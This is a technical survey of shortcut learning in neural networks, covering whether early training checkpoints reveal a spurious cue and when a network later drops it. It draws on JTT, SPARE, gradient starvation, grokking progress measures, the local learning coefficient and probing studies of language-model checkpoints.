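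Prediction depth does not identify the cue, and a low depth is suspicious only if the core feature is hard to learn. Handwritten digits have a low depth whether they are the shortcut or the core feature. The layers to watch may also differ between networks. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained some blocks of layers on data with a shortcut and other blocks of the same network on data without it. No single block accounted for all the harm. Shallow layers mostly encoded the shortcut, which fits the idea behind prediction depth, but deep layers mostly lost the core feature, and the pattern varied with the dataset and the architecture. A peak in the early layers therefore reflects only part of the harm.

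### Would the first run have kept the shortcut?

The accuracies in the table come from networks trained on rebalanced data. To show that early inspection can predict a run's outcome, researchers would have to keep training the first network on the original data and then test it on distinguishing inputs.

A few results come close to identifying a shortcut from the first epochs. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, the early gap in loss appeared with shortcuts that harmed the trained network but not with harmless ones. However, they compared features that differ greatly in difficulty, such as colour and digit. Yang and colleagues found an early association between green leaves and insects in a set of ImageNet photographs, and heat maps showed the network still attending to leaves at the end of ordinary training. Yet the trained network correctly classified 80.8% of the frogs in the group that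 conflicted with this association, so it can't have been relying on leaves alone.

On the coloured digits, an early checkpoint that followed colour alone would have identified the right shortcut but overstated how far the finished network relied on it. A network trained with the usual loss partly learned the digits too, and eventually got about 45% of the conflicting images right. The network that Nam and colleagues biased on purpose stayed close to guessing on those images. The ordinary network had learned too much about digits to serve as the biased network in LfF. When the researchers used it in that role, the second network's accuracy on images with unrelated colours was only 50%, compared with 74% in the standard method.

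Something similar seems to happen with Waterbirds. The figures from Liu and colleagues imply that when its training stopped, JTT's first network misclassified about 38% of the land birds on water as well as the 87.5% of water birds on land. Giving the two groups equal weight, pₜ is about 0.63 and gₜ about 0.37, for a reliance score of +0.25. Their finished ordinary network got 73.3% and 72.6% of these two groups right, for a score of −0.46. The comparison is rough because the networks had different training settings, the first score is for training images and the second for test images, and the researchers had tuned the ordinary network for worst-group accuracy. Still, a forecast that the network would generally follow the background would have been wrong for most of the mismatched test images.

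Liu and colleagues used four datasets on which earlier work had already found that shortcuts lowered worst-group accuracy. That choice is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it doesn't allow an estimate of how often a shortcut visible after two epochs disappears by the end of a run. A developer who inspects an early checkpoint needs this false-alarm rate.

### Conditions under which early inspection fails

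These methods need the shortcut to be clearly easier to learn than the core feature. As the two noise-to-signal ratios approach each other, the bound in SPARE's theorem becomes too loose to be useful, and the early outputs may no longer separate the groups. Qiu and colleagues found in 2024 that networks can learn a shortcut and a core feature in overlapping phases. Even a correct ranking of difficulty may not be enough to predict how much a network will rely on the shortcut. When Murali and colleagues paired a very easy shortcut (depth 1.1) with an easy core feature (2.2), accuracy without the shortcut averaged 69% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so reliance on the shortcut evidently varied widely between runs with the same two features.

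Label noise is a problem because, as Nam and colleagues point out, networks are late to learn both mislabelled examples and those that conflict with the shortcut. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, even a network that recognized every bird perfectly would produce a list of about 240 errors, as many as there are birds on mismatched backgrounds. JTT would then repeat each wrong label 100 times. This example follows from how JTT works, not from an experiment. Inspecting a checkpoint on a test set with carefully checked labels would avoid the problem.

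The stopping epoch must also fall within a limited range. If training of the first network stops too early, many of its errors may come only from predicting the more common label. If training runs too long, the network memorizes the conflicting examples and the list of errors shrinks or becomes empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried stopping points between 20 and 100 epochs and found worst-group accuracy was high only between about 40 and 60.

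The right epoch in one setup is a poor guide to the right epoch in another. JTT used the outputs of its Waterbirds network after about 4,500 updates, and SPARE used those of its own after about 75, at a learning rate ten times as high. When the data contain two shortcuts, the choice of epoch can determine which one the method corrects. Yang and colleagues tested JTT on images of cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the label. When JTT's first network was trained for one epoch, the final network lost 8.1 points of accuracy on mismatched backgrounds and 13.3 on mismatched objects. With two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3.

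Researchers normally choose the stopping epoch and other settings using group labels on a validation set, a separate collection of examples. For JTT on Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, without group labels, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and LfF's fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four figures are below those for ordinary training in the table, although the researchers used group labels to choose the settings for ordinary training. The need for group labels makes the method partly circular for forecasting, because someone must already suspect the shortcut to label the groups.

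SPARE depends less on such labels because its theory limits the search to the first few epochs. On the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues still used labelled validation groups to choose between one epoch and two. For the photographs with the insects and leaves, they had no group labels, so they looked through the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and recognized the shortcut by eye. Inspecting clusters this way works when a person can see what the images in a cluster have in common.

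Recent evaluations suggest that choosing the settings remains a weak point. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that JTT's success depends on which subgroups the developer defines. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) finds that small changes in settings can drastically alter the results of other correction methods, including Group DRO. One test replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy, an automatic tool for finding shortcuts. On the Follicles dataset, choosing a model by validation scores based on these labels worked about as well as choosing one at random. The researchers suggest that SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one being corrected.

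## When is an early shortcut dropped, and when does it stay?

The errors and clusters from the first epochs can show which shortcut a classifier has picked up, but not how long the classifier will keep it. A linear model with two inputs is simple enough to show exactly what determines how long a shortcut lasts.

### A shortcut and a core feature in linear regression

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every label is +1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label's sign but is faint, with a value of +0.1 or −0.1. The shortcut has a value of +1 or −1, and its correlation with the label is r. If the two features disagree in sign on a share α of the training examples, then r = 1 − 2α.

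The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Let p be the size of the core feature's contribution and q the size of the shortcut's. When the label is +1, the output is p + q if the features agree and p − q if they disagree. Gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error gives

dp/dt = 0.01(1 − p − rq)  and  dq/dt = r − rp − q

The factor 0.01 is the square of the core feature's scale, and it makes the core feature a hundred times slower to learn. Both contributions start at zero. The shortcut takes over after a time of about 1, and from then on q stays close to r(1 − p). Putting that into the first equation gives

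dp/dt ≈ 0.01(1 − r²)(1 − p)

The core feature slowly replaces the shortcut over a time of about 1/(0.01(1 − r²)). On distinguishing inputs, the model's prediction changes from the shortcut's to the core feature's when p exceeds q.

| Training examples where the features disagree | r | q at time 5 | Time scale of the shortcut's decay | Time of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.78 | 278 | 163 |
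| 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 5,025 | about 3,440 |
| None | 1 | 0.98 | No decay | Never |

In the last row, learning stops once p + q reaches 1, which leaves q at about 0.99 and p at about 0.01. A CoinRun agent trained with a coin that never moves is in a similar situation.

At time 5, all three models follow the shortcut on every distinguishing input, so each has a reliance score of +1. By time 1,000, the first model's score has fallen to −1, while the other two are still at +1. By time 10,000, only the third model still follows the shortcut. Whether the early score holds therefore depends on how rare distinguishing inputs are in training and how long training lasts.

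As in the two-layer linear network, the training loss is a poor predictor of the switch. In the second case, only about 2% of the initial squared error remains at time 5, and the switch takes almost 700 times as long. Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training set, involves a similar delay. Someone who knew how to measure p could predict the switch better from two checkpoints. Between times 10 and 20, p rises by 0.034 in the first case, by 0.002 in the second and not at all in the third. But a developer who could count the conflicting examples and knew the scale of each feature could make the same prediction without a checkpoint.

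A real network might not switch at all, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it can memorize the conflicting examples instead.

### Why cross-entropy can preserve a shortcut

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes, let m be the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the network's raw output. The gradient of an example's loss with respect to that output then has size 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is about 0 and the gradient's size is about 0.5. Once the margin reaches 5, the gradient is about 75 times smaller. If a shortcut produces that margin on most of the training set, those examples contribute almost nothing to learning the core feature.

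*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a theorem for very wide networks. It splits what the network can learn into orthogonal features, where feature j has strength sⱼ and the trained network responds to it with size zⱼ*. If the training examples couple two features and the first is stronger, then

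dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

That is, making the stronger feature stronger still reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

A small experiment in the same paper shows how abruptly this can happen. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did other architectures, optimizers or standard regularizers. Every training point was already on the correct side of the boundary, so this is like the case in the table where the features never disagree.

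The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large raw outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident about easy examples, so those examples keep contributing to the gradient. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned four settings for this task.

Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence, because colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit predicted the training label 75% of the time and the colour about 85%. On a test set with the colours mostly reversed, ordinary training reached only 23.7% accuracy, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%.

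Features also compete without cross-entropy, since the third model in the table fails to learn its core feature too, but cross-entropy makes the competition last longer. Repeating the linear calculation with cross-entropy moves the switch from 163 to about 1,000 when 10% of examples conflict, and from 3,440 to about 36,000 when 0.5% do. Roughly a factor of two in these increases comes from how the two losses are scaled. The model still switches eventually, but a training run of ordinary length might end before it does.

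### Learning the core feature without forgetting the shortcut

Unlike the linear model, whose features are fixed, a neural network has to construct its own. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this with features whose difficulty could be set exactly. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One kind of feature is a parity, the product of several chosen entries, which gets much harder to learn as the number of entries grows. In a typical experiment, the shortcut is a parity of four entries, the core feature is a parity of ten others, and the two agree on 90% of examples. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units trains on fresh examples at every step.

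The network first followed the shortcut and learned the core feature later. It eventually fitted the core feature perfectly even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time, though a stronger or simpler shortcut delayed this. Qiu and colleagues derive the size of this delay. Once the network makes the best possible use of the shortcut, the gradient towards the core feature is only 4α(1 − α) times what it would be if the shortcut were uninformative. This equals the factor 1 − r² from the linear calculation, and is 0.36 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.02 when 0.5% do. With a limited training set, slower learning of the core feature also led to a worse final model.

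The two features occupied separate subnetworks, or groups of hidden units. Almost all the units that had learned the shortcut kept it, while other units learned the core feature. When the features agreed on about 60% of examples, the shortcut's weights shrank once the network had learned the core feature. When the features agreed more often, those weights stayed large even after extended training.

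To explain why, Qiu and colleagues write γ_c and γ_s for the contributions of the two subnetworks to the output. The average loss is

L = −(1 − α) log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − α log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

where φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before the network learns the core feature, the best value of γ_s is log((1 − α)/α), or about 2.2 when 10% of examples conflict. They write that the best value would fall to zero if γ_c could grow without limit, and that the shortcut persists because real training stops short of that. Setting the derivative to zero gives a different limit, ½ log((1 − α)/α), which is half the starting value. On this formula, then, the best γ_s never falls below about 1.1, however confident the network becomes about the core feature.

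A shortcut can therefore persist in the weights without determining the answers. On a distinguishing input, the output depends on γ_c − γ_s, so the network answers correctly once γ_c exceeds γ_s. If γ_s keeps to its best value, this happens when both are about 1.4. Afterwards the reliance score is −1, but the shortcut still lowers the network's confidence and could again determine the answer on inputs where the core feature is hard to detect.

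Parities make the shortcut phase and the core phase easy to tell apart. The researchers also used staircase functions, which a network can build up from simple terms to complex ones, and found that the network learned both features at the same time. In this setting, JTT and SPARE failed to pick out the conflicting examples. The overlap between the flagged examples and the truly conflicting ones (intersection over union) stayed below one half, and retraining on the flagged examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide this weakness because their shortcuts are much simpler than their core features.

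### A proof that the shortcut wins, for a time

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result about an ordinary two-layer network that trains both layers on cross-entropy. The input is again a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third entry is the shortcut. XOR is a natural test case because the first two entries predict the label only together, while the shortcut predicts it on its own.

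Training goes through three phases in the proof.

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of its output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, until the network's answer depends almost entirely on the third entry. The XOR weights grow too, but from a much smaller start.
3. For most of training, the shortcut weights grow ever more slowly. The large margins that they produce on ordinary examples exponentially suppress the growth of the XOR weights.

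As d increases, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the features agree and zero on those where they conflict. In the theorem, training stops after about the number of steps such a network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, so the result does not show that the shortcut would survive a longer run. The theorem also assumes that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d.

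If that share stays constant, the shortcut weights can overshoot their equilibrium and start to fall, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with larger shares, several hidden units picked up XOR at around step 500. They formed their own subnetwork, and the network did not fully forget the shortcut. For an idealized single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight at time

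τ* = log(√γ*/w₀)/(2α(1 − α)γ*), with γ* = log((1 − α)/α)

where w₀ is the starting size of the XOR weight and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is 0.01, this gives about 13 when 10% of examples conflict and about 103 when 0.5% do. The delay grows less steeply than in the linear regression, but for a similar reason.

A checkpoint also has to come after the first two phases to be useful. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that if JTT saves its checkpoint earlier, the misclassified examples may have little to do with the shortcut.

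### Noise in the data and in the updates

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports a switch of this kind in image classifiers trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 90% of images. It accounted for 25% of the variation in the pixels, and the digit class accounted for 17%. The network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. When the researchers added random noise to the images, colour stayed dominant, although the noise carried no information about the label.

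Their explanation is that noise gives each image a unique pattern that the network can memorize. A network that follows colour can then reduce its loss on conflicting images by memorizing their noise, without learning anything more about digits. Smaller training batches had the opposite effect, reducing reliance on colour.

The theory treats each training example as a player that pushes the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that example's loss, and the strategy with the higher payoff spreads. Under the paper's assumptions, training on the whole dataset at once leads all examples to the shortcut strategy, while training on random small batches leads them to the core strategy. Li and colleagues add that heavy early reliance on the shortcut may be very hard to reverse.

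The claim about whole-dataset training cannot hold in general, because the linear regression above also uses the whole dataset at every step and drops the shortcut whenever some examples conflict. The theorem assumes that separate subnetworks exist and that examples switch between two fixed strategies. In the experiment comparing the two kinds of training, test accuracy was 97.1% with the whole dataset and 98.1% with batches of 128, but this is weak evidence because the test images had the same association between colour and label as the training images. The gradients that individual images produced at the end of training are stronger evidence. They grouped by colour with whole-dataset training and by digit class with batches.

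### Critical learning periods

In all these examples, the training data stay the same throughout the run. A developer who finds a shortcut in an early checkpoint might instead add distinguishing inputs partway through, and would need to know whether the network can still change.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, then on clear ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained without blur. When they blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training, the damage was greatest around epoch 30, and later blurring had little or no effect.

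Networks that began with upside-down images or scrambled labels, rather than blurred images, soon caught up once the researchers corrected the data. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images contain no fine detail.

They also tracked the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how much the output changes when the weights move slightly. It rose sharply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. Blur did the most damage when the Fisher information was high. A network trained on clear images from the start relied mostly on its middle layers, but one first trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied on its upper layers instead. Its middle layers remained underdeveloped after the blur was removed.

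*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds similar behaviour in networks without nonlinear units. Critical periods in these networks depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and sources of information compete to be learned. The timing of critical periods is harder to predict. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies placed them early in training without identifying the epoch, and aims to find it.

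These experiments measure lost accuracy, not a lasting preference for one cue over another, so they are indirect evidence about shortcuts. The difference between blurred and upside-down images suggests that recovery depends on how much of its earlier learning the network can reuse, since an upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures. A shortcut may therefore be fairly easy to correct late in training if the network has also learned the core feature.

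### Present but unused

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too. They trained a classifier on Waterbirds and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. The network could recognize the birds almost as well as one trained without the shortcut, but a misleading background overrode that information. Its raw outputs were close to the sum of one contribution from the bird and another from the background, much like p and q in the linear model.

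The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on stacked images. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder image below as the core feature. When the shortcut always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The researchers then froze these networks and trained a new linear classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer, using data in which the two features were unrelated. The new classifier did well when the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the shortcut matched the label 99% or 95% of the time, the new classifier came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three kinds of image.

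Deep feature reweighting uses this test as a remedy, replacing the network's last layer with one trained on a small balanced dataset. Qiu and colleagues found that this retraining works mainly by reducing the output weights of the shortcut subnetwork, and that it helps most early in training, when the network has not yet learned the core feature well. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

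If a linear classifier can read the core feature from an early checkpoint, training a new last layer on some balanced data may be enough to correct the model. Without that step, the model may keep relying on the shortcut. In the stacked images with a perfect shortcut, a linear classifier could still read the core feature at the end of training, but the network misclassified every example in its worst group.

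## Can the internals of a checkpoint announce a later change?

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can contain a core feature it doesn't use. Looking inside a checkpoint might therefore reveal a change before it reaches the outputs. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed a research programme on how structure forms inside networks as they train, centred on phase changes, which are rapid shifts from one kind of solution to another. They hoped that detecting these shifts would let developers prevent misaligned values from forming, or stop the run. John Wentworth, commenting on the proposal, argued that phase changes matter most for safety because an observer can extrapolate from slow changes but not from sudden ones.

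A measurement that detects a past or ongoing phase change may not predict what the network will do next. Forecasting the final proxy from an early checkpoint requires knowing which solution comes next and whether the run will last long enough to reach it.

### Grokking and its hidden progress

The phase change researchers understand best is in modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized the answers to every training sum but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose quickly to nearly 100%, an example of grokking. Like a proxy, memorization fits the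 training data and fails elsewhere, though it isn't a shortcut in the usual sense because it uses no single cue.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns the numbers a and b into points on a circle at angles wa and wb, then uses trigonometric identities to find the point at angle w(a + b). For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct. With only one frequency, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five.

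They used this algorithm to define two progress measures, which change smoothly before the behaviour changes suddenly. To compute both, they split the network's outputs into waves of different frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant are kept, so it falls as those frequencies become able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them hardly affects a network that has memorized its answers, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has begun to rely on the new algorithm.

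| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

At epoch 5,000, the training and test losses were both flat, but the excluded loss had been rising for 3,600 epochs. The sudden improvement in test performance came only when the network began to lose its memorized answers.

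However, an observer at epoch 5,000 could not have computed either measure, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the finished network. Other runs end up with different frequencies. The team trained three networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and varied only the random seed. These networks had six, five and seven key frequencies, and no frequency was common to all three. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

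Two other measurements by Nanda and colleagues need less hindsight. The first is how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, which an observer can calculate without knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. But it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already dropping. The second is the sum of the squared weights, which fell smoothly throughout circuit formation. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the algorithm, so it could have alerted an observer to a change, but it would not have shown what the network was learning. The researchers say they have no general way to predict when a phase change will come.

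### Why the memorized solution gives way

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the replacement by weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With weight decay, training minimizes

L(θ) + (c/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and c the strength of the penalty. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into outputs. Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally large raw outputs with smaller parameters. Once the network has memorized the training data, it can still reduce the total by strengthening a more efficient circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

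In their explanation, grokking needs a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. In a simple simulation they built to check this, the generalizing circuit never grew when it was the less efficient of the two, and the network generalized without delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it needs larger parameters to store every new example, whereas a rule for addition covers new sums without larger parameters. Varma and colleagues confirmed both trends. They also inferred a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient. A network that had already generalized should then go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough subset. It did, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The critical size was the same for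 different strengths of weight decay. Near that size, a few of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, so even a long plateau doesn't prove that a network has reached its final solution.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may have an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect sharp transitions only when no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency exist, which is less likely in realistic tasks.

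These experiments did not include shortcuts, and the argument gives mixed predictions about them. A network that follows a shortcut and memorizes the exceptions has more to store as the dataset grows, so weight decay should increasingly favour the core feature. But if the training set has no exceptions, the network has nothing extra to store as the dataset grows. The shortcut may also be the more efficient circuit, in which case weight decay would help preserve it.

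### Free energy and the critical sample size

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded, gives a more general account of why one solution displaces another. It describes a Bayesian learner, which doesn't follow a single set of parameters downhill. Instead, it spreads probability over all possible settings of the parameters and shifts that probability towards settings that fit the data. In this theory a solution is a whole neighbourhood of similar settings. Its free energy F is lower when the neighbourhood has more probability. With n training examples,

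F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the solution's complexity.

The LLC depends on how precisely the parameters must be set. The set of parameters whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. For a single parameter w with loss w², λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, it is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that its parameters can vary more without raising the loss much.

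Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a lower loss. Write Δλ for the gap in LLC and ΔL for the gap in loss. The complex solution's advantage in fit is nΔL, and its disadvantage in complexity is Δλ log n. Since n grows faster than log n, more data eventually favour the complex solution. The two are level at the critical sample size n*, where

n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔL

If Δλ is 10 and ΔL is 0.01, the ratio is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. The odds change abruptly around that point. Ignoring smaller terms in the full formula, they favour the simple solution by about 19,000 to 1 at 8,000 examples, and the complex one by about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000.

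If the simple solution follows a proxy, its extra loss comes only from distinguishing inputs, so ΔL shrinks as those inputs become rarer. If ΔL falls from 0.01 to 0.001, n* rises to about 117,000. If there are no distinguishing inputs, ΔL is zero and the proxy keeps its advantage however much data there is. This agrees with the linear regression example.

The free-energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning under certain technical conditions. The claim that it also explains phase changes during gradient descent is only a conjecture, as Hoogland and colleagues stated in their 2023 proposal. They expect a connection because the geometry of the loss affects both processes. But they note that in physics a single particle cannot undergo a phase transition, and a single training run resembles a single particle. In a review of the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the theory lacks an account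 of how gradient descent relates to ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable.

The formula is also hard to use for forecasting because n counts training examples, not training steps. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied saw the same roughly 3,800 sums in every epoch, so n stayed constant, and the formula can't explain why the network took about 10,000 epochs to generalize instead of 1,000 or 100,000.

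### Stages in small transformers

The LLC can still be useful as a measurement, whatever the status of the conjecture. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it at checkpoints throughout training. The procedure starts from a checkpoint's parameters and takes many small, noisy steps. A pull towards lower loss and a tether to the checkpoint keep the parameters nearby. The estimate is

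λ̂ = nβ(average loss during the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss. If the parameters can wander without raising the loss much, the estimate is low. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in mid-training has usually not reached. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates were stable anyway if the tether was strong enough. Elliott and colleagues have since adapted the method to reinforcement learning.

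One of their models was a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages at the plateaus in the LLC curve, then looked for changes in the model that matched those stages.

- Up to step 900, it learned to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the one before it.
- From step 900 to 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the positions of tokens.
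- From step 6,500 to 17,000, in two stages, it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow again.
- In the last stage, the researchers found no significant change.

During the second stage, the parts of the network that would later form the induction circuit began to exchange information, before any measurable change in the outputs. But Hoogland and colleagues already knew about induction circuits from earlier research, and they knew what role the parts they were tracing would eventually play. Their finding doesn't show that someone looking at a checkpoint from step 5,000 would have known what was about to form.

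The second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large values. The LLC fell over the same period, which could have prompted a developer to look closer even though the test loss was steadily improving. This is probably the most useful result for detecting a change of proxy, because the model got worse only on inputs that were rare in training.

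The LLC is a single number, though, and does not describe the new solution. Hoogland and colleagues note that it can detect a change without prior knowledge of the mechanism, but someone must still interpret the change. It also gives limited advance warning. They located plateaus by smoothing the LLC curve and finding where its slope approached zero and then moved away again, which requires data from after the plateau. In a comment on the 2023 proposal, Daniel Murfet, who worked on both projects, wrote that in their limited experience such measures showed a transition under way before training and test performance did. He didn't know whether the measures could detect a structure as it began to form.

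These are two case studies of models far smaller than the language models in which reversals during pretraining have been reported. Other training seeds gave similar stages, but the researchers don't claim that the stages are universal. The theory also has trouble with some stages, because the LLC fell during parts of training in both models, while in the theory's standard examples a solution with a higher LLC replaces one with a lower LLC. The 2023 proposal listed other ways the approach might fail, such as that most learning might be gradual, or that phase changes might be so frequent that nobody could tell which ones mattered.

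### Training examples that help early and harm later

Phase changes also alter what a network learns from each training example. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measure how much one example influences another by varying the parameters around a checkpoint and recording the loss on both. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example should help the model with the other.

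They tested this on a two-layer linear network that learns about animals and plants, as in the work of Saxe and colleagues. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn about sparrows. Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered that learning. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Removing examples for only short periods had the greatest effect when their estimated influence peaked. In language models, they also found that the influence of certain tokens changed suddenly at known developmental stages. Influence measured at an early checkpoint can therefore have the wrong sign for the rest of the run.

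The theory suggests a way to find distinguishing inputs without first guessing the proxy. Suppose a Bayesian learner is moving between two solutions and gives them probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then includes the term

π(1 − π) dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example i. This term is largest for examples on which the solutions disagree most. If the two solutions were a proxy and the intended goal, those examples would be distinguishing inputs, and a developer could inspect them to work out what the proxy was. This application is an inference from the formula, since the experiments were about other kinds of transition.

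The signal is a weak early warning because it peaks when the two solutions are equally probable. It is about 4% of its maximum when the new solution has 1% of the probability, and it is absent before the transition starts.

### What linear probes miss

Many researchers study checkpoints with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The retrained last layers worked the same way for core features.

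*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied probes to 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as one about a woman being betrayed, from neutral ones, such as one about a woman being greeted. By step 4,000 their accuracy averaged about 95% across the layers, and it hardly changed after that. Someone relying on accuracy alone might conclude that the model had finished learning about morality by then.

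But a probe could take a shortcut here by recognizing words such as "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote sentences in which the moral difference depends on context, such as whether a lie is told to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to detect this difference at around step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the simpler sentences. Even on the harder set, a classifier given only individual words got 63% right. For better evidence, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. So an early probe result may reflect the test sentences more than what the model has learned.

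Reblitz-Richardson also measured fragility by adding random noise to the activations until the probe failed. On this measure, the layers seemed to keep changing long after accuracy had levelled off. But activations were about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbed the late layers less. After correcting for scale, late layers tolerated only about twice as much noise as early ones, instead of 7 to 15 times as much, and most of the apparent change after accuracy levelled off disappeared.

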